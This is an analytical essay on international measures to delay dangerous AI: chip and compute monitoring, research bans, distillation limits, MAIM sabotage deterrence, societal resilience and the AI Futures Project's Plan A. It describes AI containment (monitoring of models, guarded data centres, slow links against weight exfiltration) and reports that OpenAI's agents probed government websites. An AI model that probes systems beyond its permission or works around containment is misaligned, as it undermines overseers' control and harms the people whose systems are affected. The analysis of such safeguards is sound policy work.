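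Monitoring could raise or lower the risk of conflict. Good monitoring reassures rivals who might otherwise suspect each other of cheating. But inspectors may be spies, and a false alarm could lead to sanctions or worse. The AI Futures Project eventually wants software in data centres that would let either the United States or China stop the chips. In an unrelated crisis, each could then threaten to shut down services that the other's hospitals and businesses depend on. Requiring several parties to approve a shutdown, as Baker and colleagues suggest for enforcement in general, would reduce that danger but slow the response to a real violation.

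### When monitoring reaches ordinary computers

The AI Futures Project estimates that training one frontier model would take 5–10% of the world's phones and computers. No government could assemble that many in secret, so consumers could be left alone for now. If production of consumer hardware were on course to double, which Alexander expects in the mid-2030s at current growth rates, the project suggests taxing or capping it, or redesigning the chips so that they can't train AI.

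This estimate holds the compute requirement constant. If the requirement fell 6x a year, the share of the world's devices needed to meet it would drop from 5–10% to 0.02–0.05% in three years. The date when monitoring must include ordinary computers therefore depends much more on how fast algorithms improve than on how many laptops people buy.

The next table shows when a year of training on limited hardware would be enough to produce a model that takes 10²⁷ FLOP to train today. It ignores memory limits, which would push back the dates for a single card.

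| Yearly fall in compute needed | 16 H100e | One card as fast as an H100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2x | 2073 | 2088 |
| 3x | 2034 | 2037 |
| 6x | 2031 | 2033 |

If the treaty's limit covers gaming cards, it would affect ordinary owners before the dates in the last column. For example, if a $2,000 gaming card matches an H100 around 2031, a gaming café with 17 computers would exceed the limit. Exempting gaming cards would give anyone with about $32,000 for 16 cards a way to build a dangerous model. Once a single card is enough, inspectors would have to monitor home computers, or manufacturers would have to build restrictions into every fast chip they sell. Alexander thinks an agreement that doesn't depend on trust becomes impossible even earlier, when university hardware is enough, because anyone could be hiding a few machines. At 6x a year, that leaves about five years, and only slower algorithmic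 progress would extend it to decades.

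## Slowing the improvement and spread of algorithms

Limits on chips and training weaken as fast as algorithms improve. In the worked projection, the draft treaty's ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP would stop the dangerous model for just under four years if the compute needed to train it falls 6x a year, but for 38 years if it falls 1.2x a year.

Tightening the limit gains much less time. At an improvement rate of 6x a year, a limit ten times lower would last only 1.3 years longer, and it would bring many more harmless projects under inspection. A government that wants its plan to last until 2050 therefore has to slow the improvement and spread of algorithms.

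### Do chip limits slow research by themselves?

Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so a limit on chips might also slow algorithmic progress without imposing any further burden. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, checked this against past research. He listed 36 innovations that developers used to pre-train two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, or their predecessors. For each one, he added up the compute used to train every model in the paper that introduced it and noted the speed of the hardware. He then counted how many innovations would have been possible under various caps.

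About half would have been possible with no more than eight H100s. About half would also have been possible with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. That is roughly 10²¹ FLOP, which eight H100s can perform in under four days at 40% utilisation. Some of the examples needed far less:

| Innovation | Purpose | Compute for experiments | Hardware speed (H100 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
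| Byte-pair encoding | Splits text into pieces for the model | 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP | 0.02 |
| Transformer | Basic design of today's language models | 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 0.09 |
| RMSNorm | Keeps training stable | 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 0.15 |
| FlashAttention | Speeds up a central calculation | 6.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 2.6 |
| ZeRO | Spreads training over many chips | Negligible | 51 |

Eight H100s could repeat all the experiments in the Transformer paper in three and a half hours, and a quarter of the innovations used negligible total compute. A cap on total compute would block different research than a cap on hardware. Developing ZeRO, for example, required many chips, but only briefly.

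A cluster of eight H100s is also very hard to detect. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) knows of no method that could reliably detect every cluster of that size worldwide. The draft treaty would let people keep up to sixteen H100s without monitoring.

Barnett's figures are too low in one respect, because papers rarely report failed experiments or the later tests that show whether a method works at scale. He also counted innovations without estimating how much each mattered, and left out post-training and the private methods of companies such as OpenAI. On the other hand, researchers with fewer chips would probably use them more carefully.

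The combined speed of the hardware used to develop new algorithms has grown 2.1x a year, and the compute used in experiments has grown 2.5x a year. If these trends continue, the median algorithmic innovation in 2028 will use hardware equivalent to about 1,000 H100s. Among innovations that use more than negligible compute, the median will use about 10²⁴ FLOP. A strict cap would then prevent most experiments if researchers kept running them as they do now. But researchers may be using more chips because they have more, so the trend doesn't prove that the experiments require that many.

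The main evidence on the other side comes from experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, which suggest that the most valuable methods give their largest gains only in large models. They point out that the compute used for notable models grew about 4.1x a year, so part of what looks like a steady flow of new ideas may come from using a few old ones with bigger budgets. In their example, a series of ever larger Transformers that all use the same efficient design seems to gain 63% in efficiency each year when compared with the older LSTM design, but is always twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers. If much of the recorded progress is of this kind, it would stop when training budgets stopped growing.

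Large experiments also help researchers decide which ideas to keep. Scher cites practitioners who say many methods look good in small tests but scale poorly. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, halving compute growth nearly halves growth in AI capability.

By a rough calculation, these two views imply very different rates of progress. If a cap prevented half of all innovations, and all were equally valuable, progress would fall from 6x a year to 2.4x, and the treaty's limit would last less than eight years. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of the efficiency gains they could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale, to two changes that help more at larger scale. If a cap eliminated that whole share, progress would fall to 1.2x a year. A cap would probably slow progress less than that, since the Transformer, one of the two changes, also beat older designs on small budgets.

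Caps also slow research only where someone can enforce them. Barnett expects American export controls to slow algorithmic research in rival states very little, because those states already have enough chips for it. He works at MIRI, which wants limits on both research and chips, but his counts come from published papers that others can check.

### Guarding weights and methods

The least intrusive measure is better security at the leading companies, covering both the weights of their models and the methods and data they used to train them. A thief who takes only the methods still needs chips to train a dangerous model, but one who takes the weights of such a model can skip the training.

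Scher expects that if the leading companies neither published nor leaked their methods, outsiders would have to rely on openly available research, which might be several months behind. If progress is 6x a year, outsiders six months behind would need about 2.4 times as much compute as the leaders to reach the same capability. He doubts that company security could withstand a well-resourced state. Methods are especially hard to guard because the important part is often a small piece of knowledge that an engineer can take to a new job without copying a file. Better security would therefore delay small groups and poorer states more than a major power, and it would not stop a covert project from making its own discoveries.

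Publishing less would slow outsiders further. Large companies already keep most of their recent methods secret, but universities and open developers still publish theirs. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments begin by restricting publication and funding, because most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs. A stronger version would require certain organisations to submit their results for review before publishing them.

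Secrecy would make planning harder, though, because estimates of algorithmic progress depend on what developers reveal. The AI Futures Project's plan requires AI research to be public. As a compromise, companies could report new methods to a regulator in confidence, but spies could then target the regulator as well.

### Limits on releasing weights

A small group benefits most from open weights, because it can download a dangerous model. If a company kept the weights secret but let people use the model, the group with $10 million would have to train its own model on that model's answers. At the catch-up rates of 20x in the first year and 10x after that, it would have enough compute after about two years, or about four if it couldn't learn from the model at all. In both cases, training would take up to another year.

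A rule against releasing weights would do little harm if it applied only to models near the danger level. Universities and small companies could keep using the existing open models they depend on. Safety researchers would lose more, since they use open weights to study what happens inside a model and would need special access to the newest models.

All the leading countries would have to adopt the rule, which is harder to achieve. Many of China's flagship models are open-weight. *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk 2026) describes how the release of one of them, Kimi K3, set off a year's worth of postponed policy arguments in a single news cycle. An American ban would not apply to the Chinese company that made it. In 2013, the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of exporting countries that does not include China, added "intrusion software" to its control list. This is the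 closest precedent Scher found for international controls on a type of software.

### Limits on distillation

American companies and lawmakers have recently paid more attention to distillation. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that about 24,000 fake accounts had sent its Claude models 16 million requests, according to Huxiu's *美国加速立法应对'对抗性蒸馏'* (2026). Each account sent about 670 requests on average, few enough that it could pass for an ordinary customer.

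The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have begun sharing information to detect campaigns to copy their models by distillation. A bill in the House of Representatives, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, would have the government identify Chinese and Russian organisations that copy American models this way and consider sanctions against them. The bill had not become law by mid-November, when Hansen's *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026) argued that it would give the United States more time to develop its own models safely. Another bill, described in Johnson's *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (2026), would have a federal standards agency advise companies on defending against these attacks.

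Enforcement is difficult. Huxiu notes that American prosecutors can rarely reach offenders abroad, and that a company suing over trade secrets has trouble proving that its model's answers gave a rival a particular skill. Distillation is also a standard technique with many legitimate uses, such as making a smaller version of one's own model. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) adds that foreign developers buy records of conversations that other people had through legitimate accounts. Blocking every fake account would not prevent this. Developers also don't need an account to distill a model whose weights are open. The American company Thinking Machines reportedly used a Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K2.5, to generate some of its early training data.

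Even perfect enforcement against distillation would delay a well-funded follower for only a limited time. If distillation explains the entire difference between the 20x catch-up rate and the 6x rate for leaders, stopping it would set followers back by about eight months in the first year. That delay is still useful for a measure that intrudes on few people, mainly customers who would have to prove who they are.

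### Banning some research

The measures so far slow the spread of algorithms but do little to slow their discovery. To slow discovery, the draft treaty would ban research that makes general AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It would also ban work on training across scattered sites, on better AI chips and on better ways to make them. States could not fund, host, teach or publish prohibited work. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, medical diagnosis or self-driving cars, would stay legal. An international office would decide which borderline projects could continue under supervision.

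Scher and colleagues worry about steady progress and sudden jumps in algorithms. They also worry that methods unlike today's neural networks might need so little compute that inspecting data centres would be pointless.

To check compliance, Scher lists 28 mechanisms, some of which he thinks may prove undesirable on closer inspection. They fall into four groups:

| Target | Number | Examples | Precedent | Main weakness |
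|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Rewards for whistleblowers, interviews, searches, sting operations | An American financial regulator has paid whistleblowers over $2 billion since 2010 | A few researchers with a few chips leave little trace |
| Known AI organisations | 12 | Resident auditors, automated code review, checks before publication | Inspectors have been stationed at every American nuclear plant since 1978 | Staff can do forbidden work elsewhere |
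| Registered chips | 5 | Checking training code for new methods, screening what users ask models to do | Cloud companies look for unauthorised cryptocurrency mining | Hidden chips escape the checks |
| Spread of tools and knowledge | 3 | Protecting methods, keeping models that can do AI research out of circulation | The "intrusion software" controls | States can steal what companies hold |

Some of these measures are weaker than their precedents suggest. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand an inspection of any site in another member state at short notice, but no member has ever done so. American intelligence agencies give their staff lie-detector tests, although scientists have not established that the tests work for screening.

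Checking the training code on registered chips may be especially useful. A covert project might discover a new method on a small hidden cluster, but if it used the method on a large registered cluster, inspectors could notice the unfamiliar code. To avoid this, the project would need a large hidden cluster as well.

The number of people to watch is fairly small. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. Tens of millions have some basic AI knowledge, for example from an online machine learning course, and watching all of them would be impractical. But Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable figure for those who could advance the frontier, and interviewing that many people every year is practical.

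Most of the effect would come from people obeying the law. Scher guesses that criminalising the research would cut research effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls this speculative. If the rate of progress scales with the square root of effort, also a guess, progress would fall from 6x a year to 1.8x at 10% effort, or 1.2x at 1%. The treaty's training limit would then last 12 to 38 years instead of four.

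### What earlier research controls achieved

Nuclear secrecy is the strictest precedent. The American Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapon design secret by default, even if a private citizen worked it out independently. The Soviet Union, with help from spies, tested a bomb three years later. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, and the difficulty of producing enriched uranium and plutonium has probably done more than secrecy to keep the number that low.

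Governments also used incentives. From 1994, the International Science and Technology Center gave former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work so that they would not sell their skills. Thousands of AI researchers would need new jobs after a ban, so a similar programme would make sense for them.

Cryptography, the science of secret codes, is a closer parallel because its methods are mathematics that anyone can copy. For about thirty years after the Second World War, the American and British governments did most of the advanced work, partly because the machines were expensive. In the 1970s, academics published methods that British government mathematicians had already found and kept secret. Computers then became cheap enough for anyone to use the methods. The United States classed encryption as a military export until 1996 and issued hundreds of secrecy orders on related patents, but could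 not stop the technology from spreading.

Biologists accepted limits more willingly. At the Asilomar conference in 1975, they agreed on voluntary guidelines for combining DNA from different organisms, which ruled out some experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous germs. Accepting the guidelines was easier because most of the field could continue. They had no effect on governments that wanted weapons. The Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons programme for years after signing the 1972 treaty against such weapons.

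These cases suggest that research controls can delay others by some years, and longer when the work also needs scarce equipment or materials. None of these controls stopped a determined state's progress for decades. A research ban is therefore much more promising alongside chip controls than alone.

### Objections to a research ban

Many scientists would object that a government should not forbid them to think about mathematics or tell others what they found. The ban would make some teaching and publishing a crime, and its enforcers could search researchers' files. American courts have never settled whether even nuclear secrecy is compatible with free speech. The government sued in 1979 to stop a magazine from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. Scher himself warns that governments could misuse the mechanisms for political repression.

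Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea". They defend this one because, if algorithms kept improving, the alternative might be monitoring home computers. Watching tens of thousands of specialists is much less intrusive than watching hundreds of millions of computer owners. This argument works only if the ban slows research enough. If too much research continued despite the ban, the public would end up with both the research restrictions and the monitoring of home computers.

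A ban could also hold back safety research, because techniques that make a model safer often make it more useful. Training models on human feedback, for example, made them less likely to give harmful answers and turned them into successful products. Some companies hope that advanced AI systems will solve the safety problem, and a ban would stop those companies from building them. Scher and colleagues answer that early systems may not be capable enough to solve it or safe enough to trust with it. Supervised research on existing models could continue under the treaty, but nobody could check whether its results hold for more capable models.

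The boundary between banned and permitted research would be difficult to draw. A team that improves a model for medical scans may find a trick that works for every neural network. FlashAttention speeds up the standard attention calculation without changing its results, so a ban that covered it would also restrict ordinary software engineering. An office that answers questions and reviews plans in advance would prevent many accidental violations. However, Scher concedes that it is hard to predict where research will lead, and cautious scientists would probably give up harmless work near the boundary.

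### When AI systems do the research

The most serious threat to a ban is software that can replace AI researchers. Scher expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement takes effect. A covert project would then not need rare experts, who might talk to inspectors. It could run many copies of a model on hidden chips instead, so the scarcity of skilled people would no longer limit it.

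How fast such a project could go depends on whether extra research labour can make up for a lack of chips for experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, looked at how AI companies responded as compute became cheaper relative to researchers. They used this equation:

*log(compute ÷ researchers) = σ × log(wage ÷ price of compute) + constant*

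If wages rise 1% relative to the price of compute, a company uses σ% more compute per researcher. If σ is above 1, labour and compute can largely replace each other, so a huge number of AI researchers could make rapid progress with few experiments, but if σ is below 1, progress stalls without more experiments.

With 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.6. But experiments need more compute as frontier models grow, so they also measured compute by the number of near-frontier experiments it could run, and the estimate fell to about zero. The data don't show which estimate is right, partly because Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that human labour could still hold research back if AI agents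 can do only some of the work.

If σ is near zero, chip limits would also slow automated research. If it is 2.6, the ban would have to keep capable automated researchers away from hidden chips. Scher suggests allowing registered chips to run only approved models, and screening users' requests to those models. Closely monitoring software raises fewer legal and moral objections than closely monitoring scientists. He also mentions limiting code to 5% of a new model's training data to make the model worse at AI research. That would sacrifice some of the most popular uses of AI, and no test can yet prove that a model lacks a skill.

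The danger level is the point at which a model can do most AI research by itself, so a plan that keeps everyone below it also keeps the best research tool from anyone who breaks the rules. A ban aimed at human researchers will achieve much less if it begins after the weights of such a model have spread.

### The price and the delay

The first row below is based on guesses about the cost per researcher. Monitoring 50,000 researchers at $20,000 each would cost $1 billion a year, and paying them $200,000 each to do something else would cost $10 billion. The total is about 1% of what companies spend on AI.

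| Cost | Security and less publication | Limits on weights and distillation | Research ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public spending | Small, since companies pay for most of the security | Perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a year | About $11 billion a year |
| Forgone benefits | Slower progress at universities and smaller companies | Less access to the newest models | Models improve much more slowly and stay expensive to run |
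| Privacy and freedom | Background checks and secrecy for staff | Identity checks for customers | Monitoring, searches and limits on speech for tens of thousands of people |
| Risk of conflict | Low | Sanctions and retaliation | Accusations that a state can't easily disprove |

Retaliation is a real possibility. Tom's Hardware reports that China rejects the distillation claims and has promised "countermeasures" if the United States uses them to hold back Chinese AI. The benefits lost to a research ban are by far the largest item in the table, because better algorithms also make permitted models cheaper to run.

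The delays again assume a danger level of 10²⁷ FLOP. The last column assumes that the ban cuts research effort to between 1% and 10%, as Scher guesses, and that progress scales with the square root of effort.

| Actor | Secrecy and limits on weights and distillation | Wait for enough compute under a research ban |
|---|---|---|
| Covert project with 30,000 hidden H100e | Some months at most, because a state can steal methods | 1.7 to 5.5 years instead of about half a year |
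| State outside any agreement | None if it has 80,000 H100e or more | None if it has 80,000 H100e or more |
| Company | Little for a leader, some months for a follower | As long as governments enforce the law |
| Small group with $10 million | About two years after a dangerous model exists, or four if distillation also stops | 9 to 15 years instead of four |

Falling chip prices limit the ban's effect on the small group. If chips also stopped getting cheaper, the group would have to wait 16 to 50 years. This is a strong argument for including chip research in a ban meant to last for decades, although including it would also deprive everyone else of cheaper computing.

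## Deterrence, defence and limited delay as alternatives to blocking

Chip controls, inspections and research bans all keep an actor from getting something it needs to build a dangerous model. Some strategists would instead leave the actor its chips and methods and threaten to wreck the project, prepare society for what the model could do, or have the leading states build the model later under joint supervision. One reason is that blocking costs more and intrudes on more people each year as the compute needed to build such a model falls.

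### Threatening to disable a rival's project

The best-known deterrence proposal is mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War stand-off in which neither side dared to launch nuclear weapons because the other could still destroy it in return.

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that the first state to have superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental work, might quickly develop weapons that even a nuclear power could not resist. Its rivals could not rely on promises of peaceful use, so they would sabotage the project before it was finished. If every state expects this, none gains by racing. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that the threat of sabotage will delay superintelligence for some years,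 until states can move to a system they can verify.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose that the main trigger for a response be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors without human researchers. A model at the danger level would make this possible. The response would escalate in steps that both sides know in advance, from covert tampering with training runs through open cyberattacks to missile strikes on data centres, and the rival could back down at each step. They also want states to build data centres far from cities and let others see what happens inside.

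### What the threat needs in order to work

This kind of deterrence needs reliable detection, a trigger that both sides recognise, the ability to stop the project and some limit on escalation, and critics doubt each of these.

Spies can count chips and photograph data centres, but they may miss a better algorithm. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Jason Ross Arnold, AI Frontiers, 2025) gives the example of DeepSeek's R1 model, which surprised senior American officials in January 2025. Spies could also see chips stockpiled for an ordinary cloud service and mistake them for evidence of a race to superintelligence.

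Suppose a rival has a 2% chance of crossing the line in any year, and that intelligence agencies detect 90% of violations and raise a false alarm in 5% of years without one. Almost three-quarters of alarms would then be false, and the chance of at least one false alarm in ten years would be about 40%.

The trigger is hard to define because AI research becomes automated bit by bit. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, contrast this with a nuclear launch, which is unmistakable. A rival could advance in steps too small for anyone to start a war over. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis adds that a government that waits for AI to begin recursively improving itself may have too little time to respond.

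Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months to years between a recursion and superintelligence, and that a threat can work without a precise line. American generals have indicated that they would respond to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear force, and rivals seem unwilling to test what counts as sufficient. But taking down a power grid is a single act that a government can decide against, whereas companies automate a little more of their research with each new model and can't reliably predict how capable the next one will be.

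Sabotage must also stop the project, but may only interrupt it. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that either the United States or China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Abecassis notes that Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have.

If sabotage destroyed 11% of the chips in a project with 300,000 H100e, the training run in the worked projection would take 109 days instead of 97. Destroying half the chips would lengthen it to 194 days. Destroying 90% would delay the model by a little over a year if algorithms improve 6x a year. In the war games that Abecassis describes, the two countries often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed them without stopping either one.

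Whether a likely delay is enough to deter the builder depends on what it hopes to gain:

*the builder holds back only if (chance that sabotage succeeds × resulting loss) > (chance that it fails × resulting gain)*

If a builder would gain ten times as much from finishing its project as it would lose from sabotage, sabotage needs at least a 91% chance of success to deter it. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, also argue that a builder that gives in loses its programme, just as it would if a rival destroyed it. The rival could raise the stakes by threatening targets unrelated to AI, but that would bring both sides closer to war. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even against a builder that carries on, because protecting the project would use up money and time, and refusing to negotiate would reveal the builder's intentions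 to other states.

Sabotage could also start the war it is meant to prevent. Wildeford and Delaney point out that American nuclear policy in 2018 allowed for a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack, so China's leaders might prefer to risk American dominance rather than sabotage American AI projects. If developers learn to keep hackers and saboteurs out, missiles would be the only remaining threat, a situation that *Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers dangerously unstable.

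Hendrycks and Khoja think these critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from building superintelligence at all, since frightened states might attack even without MAIM, and with less warning. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) also considers such attacks possible, because a government might accept a risk of nuclear war to avoid being conquered. That possibility is a good reason to discuss triggers in advance, but it doesn't make sabotage more likely to succeed.

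Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at advanced chip production or large concentrations of compute, which outsiders can observe. Hendrycks and Khoja also want inspections, backed by the threat of disabling projects that break the rules. In this form, deterrence enforces limits on chips and training rather than replacing them. It also becomes outdated along with those limits, because once a few hundred H100e are enough to train a dangerous model, no air force could strike every building that might hold them.

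### Preparing before a capability spreads

Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, with no moment when one country can suddenly dominate the rest. He would drop the threats and have the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He wants both to invest mainly in resilience, the ability to keep functioning during an attack and recover afterwards. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise aims to avoid disaster whatever the pace of progress. In July 2026 RAND added a competitive motive for resilience, arguing that a country that isn't first to develop advanced AI could still take the lead later if it copes better with the disruption.

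Some of these measures would make blocking harder. Mazarr suggests hiding and dispersing AI infrastructure so that no one can destroy it in a first strike. Inspectors would then have more trouble finding the chips.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to society as a whole. It describes harm as the result of five steps: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it, the use does some initial harm, and wider damage follows. Chip controls and research bans address the first two steps, while adaptation addresses the other three and takes as given who has the capability.

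One example is a criminal who uses a model to write convincing emails that trick a company's staff into giving away secrets. The company can make the attempt harder by hiding its employees' contact details. It can make success less likely by training staff and letting only a few of them see the most sensitive files. It can also limit the damage by planting false documents among the real ones. None of these measures restricts honest users of the model, whereas removing a model's knowledge of viruses would hinder students and doctors as well as terrorists.

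The leading developers' head start provides some time to prepare. Heim and Pilz call the time between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread the "critical period". They want companies to tell governments about such discoveries and to use their best models to build defensive tools before others catch up.

The length of the critical period depends on the follower. The small group with $10 million would need two to four years, but a state with 80,000 H100e would need only the time it takes to learn the methods and train the model. Releasing the weights would end the period immediately. Pilz and colleagues warn that developers may not notice a dangerous capability until the public is already using the model, in which case there may be no head start.

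### A cheap defence and an expensive one

If a new model can find serious flaws in almost any software, its developer could let defenders use it first. If 10,000 widely used programs each need $100,000 of checking and repair, the work would cost $1 billion. If 90% of computers install the repairs automatically, and owners replace half of the rest every three years, about 6% of all computers will still be vulnerable after two years. Hospitals and factories with old machines would need backups and repair plans.

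These figures are assumptions, but even a cost 100 times higher would be only a tenth of what companies spend on AI each year. Defence is cheap here because programmers can repair each flaw once and copy the repair to millions of machines.

Suppose the model can guide a novice through making a new virus. Nobody can develop a vaccine before knowing which virus it has to stop. Britain approved its first COVID-19 vaccine almost eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome. If 100 people are infected at first and that number doubles every four days, the virus could reach all 8 billion people in 105 days. Real outbreaks slow down as people stay at home or become immune, but even a vaccine that took 100 days would come too late for many.

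Governments would therefore need to prepare defences in advance that work against any airborne virus. Giving everyone in the world a $20 reusable mask would cost $160 billion, and people would still have to put it on in time. Requiring companies that sell custom DNA to check their orders for dangerous sequences would be much cheaper. These checks could stop a novice, but not a state with its own equipment.

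Heim and Pilz recommend acting early, including by tightening controls on compute, when capabilities favour the attacker this heavily or when nobody can control a model. Even leading supporters of preparation therefore want blocking when society can't prepare for a danger in time.

### A ceiling that rises until 2040

Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal of July 2026, would block dangerous AI only until people know how to build it safely. The group calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. In its scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without government action, and the plan delays it until 2040.

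The United States and China would first move almost all AI chips to data centres that both can audit. From the early 2030s, existing companies would train more capable models there, up to a ceiling that the two governments raise together. Everyone in the world could use these models. Other countries would get data centres and a share of the wealth in return for following the rules.

In the mid-2030s, the two governments would hold the ceiling on AI capability at roughly the level of the most brilliant people. Huge numbers of AI systems at that level would then work on alignment, the problem of making AI reliably do what people intend. No one would build more capable systems until people were very sure of the solution, perhaps around 2040.

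Scott Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten why the plan has an end date. Agreements between rivals tend to break down. The START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades, but Russia suspended the last one in 2023 and it expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Covert projects make progress in the meantime, and university hardware may eventually be enough to train a dangerous model. Waiting also leaves the world exposed to nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers that advanced AI might help prevent.

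The hardware problem makes the 2040 date ambitious. At the start of 2040, a year of training on sixteen H100s will still be too little to produce the model in the worked projection only if the compute needed falls by less than about 1.9x a year. If the danger level is 10²⁹ FLOP, a fall of 2.7x a year would be slow enough. Plan A therefore depends on its measures to slow algorithms at least as much as on its audits.

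Plan A also allows AI systems as capable as the best scientists, which are above the danger level because they could do AI research. Its safety depends on keeping those models inside guarded data centres. Other AI systems would monitor everything the models do, guards would search people for storage devices, and connections would be so slow that sending out a model's weights would take decades.

The slow connections would be hard to combine with public use. If a one-terabyte file must take 20 years to send, a data centre can send out only 1.6 kilobytes, or about 270 words, a second. That might suit a research site, but a site with millions of customers would need far larger models or very good checks on its outgoing traffic.

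Rodriguez and Cox report that Plan A's developers give it, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15% even if the plan is carried out. If his estimate is right, a government that wanted to keep that risk below 5% would have to reject Plan A unless every alternative was worse, as he believes.

Others would wait longer. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one commenter preferred Plan S, a stricter option that aims for a delay of more than 25 years. The project says Plan S might be better. Another proposal was to let algorithms improve but heavily restrict the supply of chips, which its supporter thought could gain 15 to 30 years. Some commenters wanted to stop researchers from sharing their results. The project replied that this would make it harder for the public to judge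 the risks, but it was open to the idea with enough political support.

People who want faster progress object to the delay itself. Alexander answers that the permitted models would still bring extraordinary growth and cure many diseases in the 2030s. If he is right, the plan would sacrifice far less of this benefit than a permanent halt. But he relies on the same forecasts of very powerful AI that make the danger seem urgent.

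### The calls to slow down and the talks with China

Axios' *First look* (2026) presented Plan A as a call to slow everything down. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a milder proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He asked for external evaluators within AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first. According to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026), OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match that commitment, and Elon Musk also backed Amodei.

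Meta's chief executive disagreed, implying that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, went further than Amodei. He resigned and warned that AI could kill all humans, NDTV reported in September 2026. Later that month, OpenAI paused training of its latest models after its agents had probed government websites, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026).

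A slowdown by the leading companies would not stop a state that already has enough chips, but it would still help, because followers progress more slowly when they have no dangerous model to copy. Companies that didn't join the slowdown would catch up with those that did, which is why Amodei wants coordination.

Governments have agreed to much less. President Trump promised never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press's *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). After his summit with President Xi in September, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) says the next exchange was due by November. Regular talks could prepare the way for joint audits and a shared ceiling, but they fall far short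 of either.

Self-interest might take the two countries further. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that can each race or pause, and calculates how bad the consequences of racing have to be before pausing serves their own interests. The leader can pause from a position of strength, while the state behind is tempted to cut corners to catch up. Alexander thinks China also has a reason to agree, because it is losing the race and an enforced tie would improve its position.

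### What the alternatives cost and whom they delay

The spending figures below are rough guesses, apart from those taken from the examples above.

| Cost | Deterrence | Defence | Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public spending | Perhaps several billion dollars a year for spying and sabotage | $1 billion for the software and $160 billion for the masks | About $4 billion a year for inspectors, plus the cost of moving chips |
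| Forgone benefits | Small unless someone strikes a data centre | Small | Better models arrive years later |
| Privacy and freedom | More spying on researchers | Checks on buyers of DNA and similar goods | Close monitoring of data centres and limits on some research |
| Risk of conflict | Highest of the three | Low, unless a rival mistakes it for preparation to attack | Lower while the agreement holds, higher if it collapses |

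The delays again assume a danger level of 10²⁷ FLOP.

| Actor | Deterrence | Defence | Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert project in a signatory state | None until someone finds it | None | Over a decade by the AI Futures Project's estimate, but little if algorithms keep improving 6x a year |
| State outside any agreement | From days to about a year for each successful attack | None | None if it already has 80,000 H100e |
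| Company | Only if its government gives in to the threat | None | Until the ceiling rises above the danger level |
| Small group | None, since it offers no clear target | None | Until 2040 with sixteen H100s, if the compute needed falls by less than 1.9x a year |

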